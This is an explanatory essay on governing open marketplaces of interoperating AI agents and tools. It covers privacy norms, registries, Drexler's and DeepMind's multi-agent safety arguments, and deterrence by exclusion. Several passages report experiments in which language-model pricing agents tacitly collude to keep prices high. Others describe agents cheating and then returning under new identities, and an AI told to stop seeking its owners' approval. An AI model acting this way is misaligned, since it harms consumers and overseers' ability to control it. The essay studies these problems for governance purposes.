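# Whether values can be enforced across an open marketplace of interoperating AI services

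## What an open market of AI services is, and what enforcing a value in it means

An open marketplace of AI services is a network in which independently built AI systems and tools can find, call and pay one another, with no owner who controls them all. An AI service here means anything an AI system can call over a network to get a task done, such as another AI system or an ordinary program that checks stock levels or converts currencies. These networks grew quickly in 2025 and 2026, once companies settled on common formats for connecting services. Work on the safety of single AI models doesn't settle whether anyone can hold a whole network to a value such as privacy when its parts have different makers and strangers can add new parts at any time.

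A shopper wants a washing machine for under $600 and tells the shopping agent on her phone. A consumer software company built that agent on a language model it rents from an AI laboratory. The agent searches a public registry maintained by volunteers from several firms and finds a product-comparison service. A freelance programmer wrote the service and runs it on a cloud company's servers. The agent sends the service the shopper's requirements, receives a ranked list, and contacts the agent of the retailer at the top. The retailer bought its agent from a software vendor, which uses a second laboratory's model. The two agents settle a price and a delivery date, the shopper approves the order, a digital wallet company supplies her payment credential, and the retailer's payment processor takes the money.

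That makes ten parties besides the shopper, who is the agent's principal (the person it acts for), and no contract binds them all. The programmer may have an agreement only with the cloud company. His service might favour retailers who pay him, or keep a copy of every request. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) raise nearly the same case as a hypothetical in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. They point out that in an open environment, no review board would remove the tool and no forum would hear the complaint.

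The purchase is an illustration, but companies already offer the parts. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes a similar order in which a restaurant's agent buys ingredients from a supplier's agent, using a separate published format for each stage of the deal. Agents can also pay by card through Mastercard's Agent Pay service, which launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets the merchant and the buyer's and merchant's banks see that an agent made the purchase.

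### The parts and how they connect

An agent is an AI system that repeatedly plans a step, acts through its tools and observes the result. Reid and colleagues treat this loop as the defining feature, and describe an agent as a language model plus the software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back. The software matters for enforcement because a company can use it to add an approval step or block an action, whatever the model has produced.

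A tool, such as the comparison service in the example, is simpler. It accepts a described input and returns a described output. It need not contain any AI, though an AI may have written it. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the share of tool servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which came out of Anthropic, connects agents to tools. A protocol here is a published format that lets services from different makers work together. With one, each application and each tool needs only a single interface, whereas connecting five AI applications to ten tools separately might take fifty connectors. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and the application that runs the agent controls which servers it connects to. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong,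 Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that "capability exposure" (giving agents access to tools, in this case) "is easy to standardize, but trust is not."

The corresponding format for communication between agents is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025. An operator publishes an Agent Card, a structured description of what its agent can do, how to reach it and what security it requires. Another agent reads the card and sends a task. The task can take several exchanges, and the remote agent can pause it to ask for more information or authorisation. The retailer's agent could use such a pause to offer a different model of washing machine. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), the first stable version added signed cards, which let a client verify who issued a card but not whether its description is true. The client also does not see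 how the remote agent does its work. This design lets competitors cooperate without opening their systems to each other, but Xiong and colleagues note that it makes verification and liability harder.

A skill is a folder of instructions an agent follows to do a task, sometimes with scripts and reference material. The maker of the shopping agent might install one on how to compare warranties. A tool runs behind an interface and returns a result, but the text of a skill becomes part of the agent's instructions and can change everything the agent does afterwards, so malicious skills are a separate problem from malicious tools.

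Registries are public catalogues where people and agents find tools, skills and other agents. Each type tends to have its own registry. The official one for tools, the MCP Registry, opened as a preview in September 2025. At launch, Model Context Protocol (2025) described it as a central list of self-reported information that other companies could copy, filter and extend in their own catalogues. Publishers must prove they own the name under which they list a server. The registry's operators leave security scanning of the server's code to others, according to Model Context Protocol documentation.

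By October 2026, developers had published 1 million agent skills and users had installed them nearly 280 million times, according to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026). More than 70 agent platforms, including ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, supported the format less than a year after Anthropic published it as an open standard. Tool use also grew, with ChatGPT users' agents making 98 times as many MCP calls in August as in January, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026).

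The market in which agents bargain with strangers is much younger. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, most used agents internally or in narrow public-facing roles with strict limits, and few had deliberately connected agents to one another. The Agentic AI Foundation's list of live A2A deployments includes a link between Huawei's phone assistant and Tencent's WeChat, which joins two named partners. So although there is already substantial evidence on open trade in tools and skills, much of what we can say about open trade between agents rests on experiments and older markets.

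### Who holds the standards

The Agentic AI Foundation now looks after most of these formats. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI co-founded it in December 2025 under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. By August 2026 it had 247 member organisations, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). In October it counted ten projects, including MCP, A2A and Agent Skills (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The main format for agent payments, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), is instead going through working groups at FIDO, an industry alliance for login and authentication standards.

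The foundation's published remit does not make it a gatekeeper, meaning a party whose refusal shuts a service out of something it needs. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026), written by the chair of its governing board, describes a board that sets strategy, a technical committee that decides which projects may join, and working groups that draft proposals on subjects such as identity and security. These roles concern the standards and include no power to approve, ban or fine a service built with them. Anyone can use the skills format without joining the foundation. Anthropic handed over the name and logo of Agent Skills, which a trademark owner could in principle withhold from an offender, but a skill works just as well without the logo. A2A does not prescribe a single registry from which someone could remove an agent.

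One level down, the maintainers of the MCP Registry have the closest thing to a power over published services. Model Context Protocol's *Moderation Policy*, which dates from the preview period, allows them to remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not work. They leave up buggy servers and servers with known security holes, and they tell users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation." Removal only marks an entry as deleted in that one catalogue. The operators of other catalogues decide whether to follow, and the server keeps running for any agent that already has its address. Even if the maintainers applied the policy diligently, they would probably leave up the server of the programmer who sells places in his ranking, since a skewed comparison is neither malware nor spam and the server works.

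### From a value to a norm

A value is something people want to protect, such as privacy. A norm is a rule about conduct that serves the value and is specific enough for somebody to check. Nobody can enforce privacy itself, only particular norms that stand in for parts of it, and some of these are far harder to check than others.

One example is a rule that the shopping agent must not send the shopper's home address to the comparison service. The agent's maker can check this because every request leaves through its own software. It can also replace free text with a form whose only fields are product type, budget and country, so the agent has nowhere to enter the address. Reid and colleagues recommend such structured messages throughout their study and count them among the most effective technical measures a company can take.

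It is harder to enforce a rule that the comparison service must delete each request within thirty days and pass none of it on. A breach would happen on the programmer's rented server, where neither the shopper nor the maker of her agent can look. An auditor could inspect the server if the programmer agreed. Otherwise, an investigator could send requests containing a newly created email address and see whether advertising arrives there. This would catch some resale of data but would not show whether the service had deleted the requests.

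Now suppose the norm is that nobody may combine information from the shopper's dealings with separate services to infer something she told none of them. A pharmacy tool, a calendar tool and a furniture tool may each hold a harmless detail, but together the details may suggest that she is pregnant. The norm could be broken even if every service followed its own rules. To check for violations, someone would need to see the data flowing among all the services, and anyone with that access would also be a threat to privacy.

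The closer a norm comes to what people mean by privacy, the harder it is to check. A market could enforce the address rule perfectly and still leave shoppers with very little privacy. Anyone who claims that a network "keeps to" a value therefore needs to specify the norm.

A value can be enforced by making a breach impossible, or by detecting a breach and penalizing it. The form with fixed fields does the first, and the trap email address does the second. Payments under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) combine the two. The shopper gives her consent on a trusted screen, which produces a signed mandate. Under the protocol, the merchant must then verify that the agent is approved to buy those particular items, and the payment processor must verify that the credential covers that particular checkout. If both carry out these checks properly, a purchase outside the mandate fails. The protocol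 also produces a cryptographic record of each transaction, which AP2's *Core Concepts* presents as evidence for settling disputes.

Preventing a breach requires control over a point the act has to pass through. Punishing one requires someone to notice it, a way to trace it to a culprit, and something the culprit stands to lose. Agents are poor targets for punishment because they are hard to trace and have little to lose. Reid and colleagues observe that agent identities are transient, that dismissal and liability do not deter software, and that an agent without a fixed identity can cheat in one deal and return as a different agent in the next. The penalty therefore has to fall on a person or a company. Reid and colleagues also distinguish prevention controls from recovery controls, which detect a failure and limit its damage. Recovery does not punish the culprit, though. If a shopper cancels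 a bad order and gets her money back, the programmer who steered her to it is no worse off.

### Three tiers of governance

Who can use either method depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent in the system. Under federated governance, several organisations accept shared rules, which they negotiate among themselves or take from a mediator such as a marketplace owner. In an open environment, agents interact with no shared framework. The table shows how some basic controls change across the three tiers.

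| Control | One organisation governs all agents | Several share agreed rules | Nobody governs the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting goals and permissions | The organisation sets them for every agent | Each member sets them for its own agents, within the agreement | Each operator sets them for its own agents |
| Reading records of what happened | The organisation can log both ends of every exchange | Each member sees its own side, unless members build shared logs | Each operator sees its own side; shared records cover volunteers only |
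| Knowing who stands behind an agent | The organisation deployed it | A shared identity system can show it | No authority issues identities, and many agents carry none that others can verify |
| Undoing a harmful action | The organisation can restore an earlier state | The injured member needs cooperation, a dispute procedure or a court | The injured party must first find out whom to pursue |
| Testing the whole system | Possible, though costly | Requires a joint test environment | Counterparties are unknown in advance |

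An organisation that moves from the first tier to the second loses direct oversight of the other side's agents. An agreement can restore a good part of it, for example by requiring members to disclose which models they use or to accept common monitoring. The third tier has no such agreement, and nobody in it has the authority to make a rule for everybody or order a shutdown across operators. Reid and colleagues see two options for a company that enters this tier anyway. It can restrict its own agent so tightly that a hostile counterparty can do little harm, or it can join others in adopting voluntary standards and deal through the infrastructure they build. The second option is a form of polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities operate in one domain. In both cases, they advise the company to treat every counterparty as a possible adversary. This is sound advice for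 the company, but it does not place any limits on the programmer's server.

A company can also change tier without noticing. If it builds a customer-service agent for human callers and a caller sends an agent instead, its system now includes a component that it does not govern. The shopper's purchase also spans more than one tier. Her payment travels between companies that have accepted a payment network's rules, while the call to the comparison service follows only a message format. A norm that fails in one part of a transaction might therefore be enforced from another, if the party that controls the money cares about what happened before the sale.

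Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave in line with what people intend and value. It has mostly focused on single models, whose developers can train them, test them and hold them back from release. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) pictured advanced AI as many services for particular tasks instead of one all-purpose agent. When those services belong to different owners and trade in an open market, it is unclear whether the network as a whole can be aligned. No one can retrain the network, and testing its current members shows little about the services that will join next month. The nearest equivalent to an aligned model would be a network in which breaches of a stated norm stay rare as unfamiliar services join, and in which a service that breaks the norm cannot simply carry on under another name or in another catalogue.

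## Whether well-behaved services make a well-behaved network

Even if every service involved in the shopper's purchase kept every rule that applied to it, the network might not protect the value behind those rules. A property composes if the whole has it whenever every part does. Some norms compose and others don't, so checking services one at a time is not always enough.

If every service follows the rule "Never send the shopper's data abroad", the network does too, because data leaves the country only if some service sends it. If a domestic comparison service forwards her request to a foreign one, for example, the comparison service has broken the rule. An inspector can therefore check each service separately and ignore how they are connected, provided the rule binds everything that handles the data, including a cloud company that might back up the programmer's server to an overseas data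 centre.

Services that each stay within a limit on harm can still cause too much harm together. Suppose a small retailer's website can answer 1,000 requests a second, and each shopping agent sends ten, the most it is allowed. The site fails when the 101st agent arrives, although no agent has exceeded its limit. The retailer could prevent this by lowering every agent's limit as more arrive, because all the requests come to its own site. Many other harms build up across services without all reaching one place, and in an open marketplace nobody can add them up.

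### Ten small privacy losses

Differential privacy shows the problem in numbers. It is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person. A service adds random noise to its answers, enough that each possible answer would have been nearly as likely if that person's record had been different. Formally, a method M has privacy loss of at most ε if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

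P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

where e is about 2.718. A smaller ε means more privacy. It follows from Bayes' rule that seeing the output can multiply an observer's odds about the record by at most e^ε. For a loss of 0.5, that factor is about 1.65. An observer who thought there was a 1% chance that the shopper was pregnant could raise the estimate to about 1.6% at most.

Now suppose ten services hold her record and each makes one release with a privacy loss of 0.5, using independent noise. The probabilities of independent outputs multiply, so the worst-case losses add up to 5. The bound on the shift in odds becomes e^5, or about 148, and the same observer's estimate could rise from 1% to about 60%. The shopper has almost no guarantee left, even though each service met a fairly strict standard.

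The bound describes the worst case, and the usual result is milder. Suppose each service publishes a yes-or-no answer that is true 62% of the time, the most accurate answer that a loss of 0.5 allows. The odds shift by a factor of 148 only if all ten answers agree, which happens less than 1% of the time. Six true answers and four false ones would shift the odds by a factor of about 2.7. Still, the worst case gets worse with every service that joins. A cap of 1 on her total loss would allow ten services 0.1 each, and an eleventh with the same allowance would exceed it. A single company can enforce such a cap across its own products, but independent services have no shared record of the total. A record of every query about her would also be sensitive in itself.

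Multiple safety checks can also give less protection than they appear to. Suppose three services screen a payment and each misses 10% of frauds. If their errors are independent, all three will miss only one fraud in a thousand. If they run on the same model, they may miss the same frauds, and the combined miss rate could stay at 10%. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that such a shared failure can look exactly like genuine agreement to the people monitoring the system.

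### The case for many bounded services

Despite these problems, some researchers expect a network of services to be safer than the main alternative, a single very capable agent. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, begins with AI research, which consists of tasks such as proposing designs, training systems and testing them. As AI systems take over these tasks, progress speeds up, but no system has to rewrite itself because the improvement happens across a development process with many tools. Eventually the tools include services that build new services, and together they can extend to any task. People who want useful work done would then gain little from a single self-improving agent, which would be harder to build and control.

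The safety argument depends on each service having a limited task. A translation system, for example, has done its job once it has translated the sentence. It may need broad knowledge to translate well, but acquiring money or resisting shutdown would waste computation, and developers who optimise for quality and efficiency tend to remove waste. They can also test each component separately, restrict the information it receives and use competing systems to criticise its output.

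Drexler warned that coupled services might develop "emergent, unintended, and potentially risky agent-like behaviors," and he did not claim that safe components guarantee a safe whole. Like an economy, a system of services can also drift toward acquiring resources without any agent planning it, because local incentives reward each step. Drexler argued that developers can learn which architectures produce bad emergent behaviour and avoid them. This is reasonable for a company that assembles its own components, but in an open marketplace the architecture results from strangers' choices about which services to call, and no developer reviews it.

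Drexler's picture also predates the current AI industry. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* ("comprehensive AI services") objects that he neglected foundation models, the large general models that companies adapt to many tasks. A market with thousands of service makers may depend on a handful of these models, which would make its services less independent as critics of one another than his argument requires.

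Researchers at Google DeepMind have since made a related argument with the new protocols in mind. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, consider how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear in a network. They call this the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, and cite Drexler and Ben Goertzel's work on decentralised AI among its precursors. Their argument has four steps:

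1. Agents have different strengths, because their makers give them different tools and surround the models with different software.
2. Most buyers won't pay for the most capable model on every task, so there is steady demand for cheaper specialists.
3. Formats such as MCP and A2A let agents find and use each other's skills. To produce a financial report, one agent might get filings from a second, have a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse them, and then write the summary.
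4. As connecting agents gets cheaper, the network can handle a wider range of tasks, until it can collectively do what no member can do alone. Nobody might notice, since there would be no product launch to mark the moment.

The first step is weaker than it was, because individual agents have improved quickly and now need other agents for fewer tasks. The second step still holds, because even a company with access to a model that can do everything has reason to buy routine work more cheaply elsewhere.

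Tomašev and colleagues suggest that such a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI. An overseer cannot reliably read a large model's aims from its internal workings, but could watch, slow or stop the messages, contracts and payments between agents.

The proposal depends on a purpose-built market with safeguards such as registered identities, tamper-proof logs and controlled links to the outside world. It also includes aligning each participating agent individually, so it would add to work on single models rather than replace it. The open networks of 2026 are much harder to watch, since each operator sees only its own side of an exchange. Even complete records might not be enough, because some harms don't show up as a breach in any single transaction.

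### Harmful processes that outlast their participants

Andrew Critch's essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) is about harms of this kind. A robust agent-agnostic process continues if one participant drops out, and who fills each role makes little difference. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Anyone can lead, and a person who gets distracted hurries to catch up. If you want to keep one person from going, it may be easier to change the whole group's plan.

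In Critch's main story, companies adopt software that takes over management decisions. The automated firms make deals faster, so their rivals have to follow. The companies trade more and more with one another, faster than regulators can track. Goods become very cheap, which makes it hard to prove harm in court. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to survive. Critch then retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up. The outcome is the same each time, because competition rewards whoever takes the next step in automating.

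If a registry removed a programmer who sells places in his comparison service's ranking, it would help the shoppers he misled. But another programmer would probably make the same offer, because retailers would still want to buy places and free comparison services would still need income.

One objection is that the story tacitly depends on misaligned AI. A system that served its company's owners well would warn them of the coming disaster and try to negotiate limits with other firms. If it doesn't, it is misaligned in the familiar way, and the same failure is repeated in many companies. In Critch's defence, a system can serve its owners faithfully and still be caught in a race. Even though every board would prefer that they all slowed down, a board that fears falling behind may tell its AI to stop asking for approval, and the AI may obey. To slow down together, the boards would need an agreement,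 which more obedient AI doesn't produce.

Much therefore depends on whether well-aligned agents could make such agreements for their owners and ensure they are kept. They might be better at this than people, but nobody has tested it at the scale of an economy. Critch himself considers work on individual agents and work on the structure of their interactions complementary, and arguably both necessary.

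### High prices without an agreement

The story of the automated companies is speculative, but economists have measured a smaller process with the same structure. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run profit from each possible price and improves the estimates by trial and error. The programs could not communicate, yet they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one undercut the others, they cut their prices for a while and then gradually returned to high ones, which made undercutting unprofitable.

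For several years there was good reason to doubt that collusion between pricing algorithms mattered outside the laboratory. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) says there is little evidence that Q-learning is widely used to set prices. The programs also needed about a million rounds to learn to collude. German petrol stations change prices about once an hour, according to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), so a million rounds would take them more than a century. The same paper shows, however, that more advanced algorithms can sometimes learn to collude much faster.

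Language models don't need the long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave pricing agents a plain instruction to maximise long-run profit, and the agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the prompt's wording affected how high the prices went.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports the most varied test so far. Four sellers competed for 200 rounds. Each seller was run by the cheapest model from one of four AI companies. The agents saw recent prices and their own results, could not communicate, and received no hint about cooperating. Each unit cost 1.00 to supply, the competitive price was 1.33, and a monopolist would have charged 2.05. When all four sellers used Claude, they captured 79% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. Gemini sellers captured 72%, and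 DeepSeek sellers captured 24%. GPT sellers captured none of it because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

An inspector who examined any one of these sellers would find a firm that set its own price, for its own profit, without talking to its rivals. The norm that prices should stay near the competitive level applies to the market as a whole, and it can be broken while every seller follows the rules. Sellers can also limit competition by dividing the market, as language-model firms did without exchanging messages in an earlier experiment that *Institutional AI* (2026) replicates.

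Drexler's best reply is that collusion is fragile. He argued that it becomes harder when there are more participants, when they are more varied, and when they cannot see each other's moves. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several of these conditions in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents built on an open model. They made agents patient or short-sighted by prompting them to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

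| Sellers in the experiment of Keppo and colleagues | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

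These results mostly support Drexler, although prices rose when a third seller joined before they fell. Lee's results are less encouraging. Four sellers colluded heavily, and mixing models from different companies did not reliably reduce collusion. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, while those that included Claude were less collusive. Only the market with one seller from each company was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Lee's agents all had the same goal and saw the same price history, whereas Keppo and colleagues reduced collusion between pairs of language models most when they varied the models' goals or information. Buying models from different companies therefore looks like a weak safeguard by itself.

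The way a company connects a model to the market can also affect prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, simulated sellers of identical goods, where the cheapest seller takes every sale. Agents that set a price each round after seeing the full record of rivals' prices kept prices high. Agents that worked from summaries and updated their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds brought prices closer to the competitive level when they faced agents of the same type. An auditor who checked only the model and the prompt could miss this difference.

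All of these are simulations with a fixed set of sellers, and public data on language models that set real prices is scarce. Some field evidence exists on older pricing software. Assad and colleagues, cited by Lee, found that profit margins rose at German petrol stations after both stations in a local pair adopted it, but not when only one did.

A network can also behave better than the services in it. Bichler and colleagues also ran markets in which conventional learning algorithms competed, each optimizing only its own profit. Prices ended at competitive levels in 20 of 21 pairings, excluding those with one algorithm that often kept prices high. The rules of the market benefited consumers even though no seller was designed to help them, and Tomašev and colleagues hope to produce this effect deliberately. Critch also wants to change the rules of interaction, so the two camps are closer than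 they first appear, but an open marketplace has nobody to set those rules.

### Many hands

When many services together cause a harm, it is often unclear whom to hold responsible. In Lee's mixed markets, the model that pushed prices up earned less than the other two colluding models. DeepSeek sellers, which let others lead and priced slightly below them, earned the most. Penalizing the seller that raised its price first would largely miss the sellers that profited, but penalizing sellers for slightly undercutting a rival would punish what competition law normally encourages.

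Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Tomašev and colleagues accept that no single agent may be fully responsible for a collective outcome, and that tracing each contribution is hard. They see a precedent in corporate law, where a court can hold a company liable without working out each employee's share of the blame. But an open marketplace as a whole lacks a company's assets, directors and legal identity, so an injured shopper would have to pursue its members one by one. All three services could have followed their rules even if someone inferred her pregnancy from what each had disclosed. She might have a claim against that person, provided she could find out who it was.

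### When some members break the rule

The discussion so far has covered only services that keep their own rules. A real marketplace will contain some that don't, and norms differ greatly in how many breaches it takes to undermine them.

A norm against spam can work despite many breaches, so enforcers only have to keep spam uncommon. Someone who receives two unwanted messages in every hundred still has a usable inbox. The harm grows roughly in line with the number of breaches, recipients can filter out much of the spam themselves, and a deleted message does little lasting damage.

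Secrecy is different, because one leak is enough to destroy it. Suppose 500 services hold a copy of the shopper's medical record, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance that none of them leaks it is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. For her to have a 95% chance of a year without a leak, each service's risk would have to fall to about one in ten thousand. A network in which 99% of members behave well will almost certainly leak her record, even though it has nearly solved its spam problem.

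A rule composes if the network keeps it whenever every service does, but this doesn't determine whether the rule survives services that disobey. "Never send data abroad" composes, yet a single disobedient service can break it. A cap on total traffic to a website doesn't compose, because services that each stay under the cap can exceed it together. The cap can still hold when several services send too much traffic, if the others leave enough spare capacity.

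The calculation assumes that services fail independently and by accident. But a flaw in shared software could make many of them leak at once. Deliberate misuse is worse, because the culprit chooses the service. Someone who wants help making a nerve agent can keep asking AI services until one complies, and a public registry makes that search easier. When a norm forbids help like this, the outcome depends on the most permissive capable service far more than on the network's average conduct.

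Harmful schemes can be fragile in the same way. Drexler proposed having several different systems criticise an AI's answers, so that a deception would fail if any one of them exposed it. This works only if at least one critic is able and willing to object. Price collusion shows that participants may not be willing. In Lee's market, a seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the other three stayed at the monopoly price would have raised its profit per round from 0.20 to 0.34. But the followers stayed within a few cents of the leader, the leader responded to a new undercut only about one time in five, and prices remained high.

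Engineers can sometimes make a fragile norm more tolerant of violations by reducing what each service holds. A payment credential that works for only one checkout is of little use to a thief afterwards. A cryptographic key can be split into five pieces so that any three restore it and any two reveal nothing, so two dishonest holders can do no harm. Neither method helps when a service must read all of the information to do its job, such as interpreting medical test results. If that service leaks a patient's results, a penalty cannot make them secret again. It can only give other services a reason to be more careful.

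## When the threat of exclusion deters

No authority covers the whole of an open marketplace, so the most readily available penalty is exclusion, either by removing a service from a market or by refusing to deal with it. The threat works only if the service's maker expects to lose more from exclusion than to gain from the breach. Economists have worked out when this condition holds, often with medieval merchants in mind, who traded beyond the reach of any court that could punish cheating.

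### What exclusion costs

Suppose the freelance programmer's comparison service earns π dollars a month from honest work. Money next month is worth a little less to him than money today, partly because the service may have lost its customers by then. A discount factor δ, slightly below 1, covers both reasons. If everyone refuses to use the service from next month on, he loses

L = δπ + δ²π + δ³π + … = δπ/(1−δ)

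Now suppose he can gain G from a single breach, such as selling a copy of his customers' requests. Let p be the chance that somebody detects the breach and shuts the service out. The threat deters him if G ≤ p × L.

He loses less than L if he has a way around the ban. If he can return under a new name at a cost c, and customers treat the new service like the old one, he will do so whenever c is smaller than L. The condition becomes

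G ≤ p × min(L, c)

If a rival market would pay him π′ a month despite the ban, he loses only the difference, so π − π′ replaces π in L. The table shows three cases with π = $1,000, δ = 0.98 and p = 0.5.

| Situation (all figures invented) | Cost of exclusion | Largest breach the threat deters |
|---|---|---|
| No way back and nowhere else to trade | $49,000 | $24,500 |
| Return under a new name for $200 | $200 | $100 |
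| No cheap return, but a rival market pays $800 a month | $9,800 | $4,900 |

The condition can fail for four reasons. Cheap new identities and other places to trade explain the low limits in the last two rows. Weak detection lowers p, which reduces the limit in proportion. At a 5% chance of detection, the $24,500 limit in the first row drops to $2,450. Slow removal raises G, because a breach can keep paying until somebody acts. A breach that pays $1,000 a month and ends in removal after nine months is worth about $8,300 today, which exceeds the limit in both of the last two rows. It would have to run for more than 33 months to exceed the limit in the first row.

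The result also depends on how long the maker plans to stay. If he thinks there is a 50% chance he will close the service next month anyway, δ is about 0.5 and L is only $1,000. The threat then deters only breaches worth up to $500, even if exclusion is permanent and he has nowhere else to offer the service.

### Who has to know about a breach

Exclusion requires that someone notice the breach and that the news reach the people who could refuse to deal with the cheat. Theories of enforcement without a central authority differ mainly in how much those people need to know.

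The Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the eleventh-century Mediterranean, relied on overseas agents who could easily lie about the price a merchant's goods had fetched. Avner Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, argues that the merchants formed a coalition. Its members hired one another as agents and were all expected to shun any agent who had cheated one of them. For this to work, every merchant who might hire the agent had to hear about the cheating, including those who had never dealt with the victim.

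Historians disagree about whether the coalition existed. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, find no documented case that demonstrates it, and argue that the traders combined reputational pressure with lawsuits, much as European merchants did. Greif's reply, *The Maghribi traders* (2012), rejects their reading case by case. The surviving documents reflect thousands of agency relations but include fewer than six court papers that might concern an agency dispute. This is evidence against heavy use of the courts, but the courts may still have mattered, since a believable threat to sue seldom has to be carried out.

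A market can manage with much less information if it has a trusted record-keeper. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modelled the "law merchant", the private judges who settled disputes among medieval traders. In the model no two traders ever meet twice, and without a judge everyone cheats. With one, each deal goes as follows:

1. A trader pays a small fee to ask the judge whether his partner has any unpaid judgments.
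2. If the partner has none, they trade. Otherwise the trader refuses.
3. A trader whose partner cheats him can complain, at a cost, but only if he paid for the check beforehand.
4. The judge awards damages. He cannot force the cheat to pay, but he records an unpaid judgment, and nobody who checks will trade with the cheat again.

A trader needs to know only whether a stranger has an unpaid judgment against him. The rule about complaints gives each trader a selfish reason to make the checks that keep everyone else honest.

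The damages must be large enough to wipe out the gain from cheating, yet small enough that the cheat would rather pay than lose his future trade. That trade is worth L, calculated with π reduced by the cost of the checks. A court without police can therefore collect no more than exclusion would cost the cheat. On the invented figures above, a tribunal could collect up to $49,000 from the programmer if he had no way around a ban, but only $200 if he could buy a new name for that sum. Within this limit, the system can keep traders honest even when cheating is lucrative and enforcement is expensive. In one of Milgrom and colleagues' examples, it does so if the traders' discount factor from one deal to the next is at least 0.9, although cheating pays seven times as much as an honest deal, the check takes a third of the profit, and a complaint costs three times the profit.

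The Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade around 1200, inspired the model, but its fit with them is doubtful. Edwards and Ogilvie conclude in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (2012) that public institutions enforced contracts there. Milgrom and colleagues themselves note that the fairs controlled entry and could jail cheats. The mathematics does not depend on the history, but the fairs are poor evidence that merchants could enforce contracts without an authority.

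At the other extreme, a market might need no shared information. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sustain cooperation even if its members know only their own experience. Members deal honestly until someone cheats them. After that, they cheat everyone they meet, so cheating spreads until it reaches the person who started it. People stay honest because they fear starting this chain.

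Deterrence depends on everyone responding to incentives. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022) considers populations in which each member has a small, fixed chance of being someone who always cheats. In a large enough anonymous population of this kind, cooperation almost disappears, however patient the others are. An open marketplace of AI services will contain some members who always cheat.

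Kandori's other result, which is more useful here, is that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial arrangement if each member carries a label, such as a reputation, membership or licence, that others update by a fixed rule. A trader needs to see only his partner's current label, but whoever updates it may need to know more. If people punish a cheat by cheating him back, the record must show that he deserved it, or the punishers will look like cheats themselves. Exclusion requires a simpler record than harsher retaliation does. When people can refuse to deal with a cheat, Wolitzky explains, a record of each member's own conduct is enough, because nobody profits from turning away an honest partner.

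### New names and other markets

Labels fail to deter cheating if a cheat can drop a bad one. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies an online community in which everyone can see the full history attached to every name, but anyone can take a new name for free. Members meet at random, and each can cooperate or cheat. If names were permanent, members could stay honest by punishing whoever cheated in the previous round, but when new names are free, the cheat comes back as a newcomer.

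The remedy is for newcomers to "pay their dues". Established members treat them badly at first, so nobody wants to become a newcomer again. On eBay, for example, new sellers may have to accept lower prices. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement does much better. If a share α of members leaves each round and newcomers replace them, the best average payoff is

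1 − α/(2 − α)

compared with 1 under permanent names. At a turnover of 10% a round, the community loses about 5% of the benefits of cooperation.

Dues work by raising c, the cost of returning under a new name. Suppose customers gave new comparison services no paid work for six months. Returning under a $200 name would then cost the programmer about $5,800, and the largest breach the threat of exclusion deters would rise from $100 to about $2,900. But every honest newcomer would also lose six months' income, a serious drawback in a market whose main attraction is that strangers can join.

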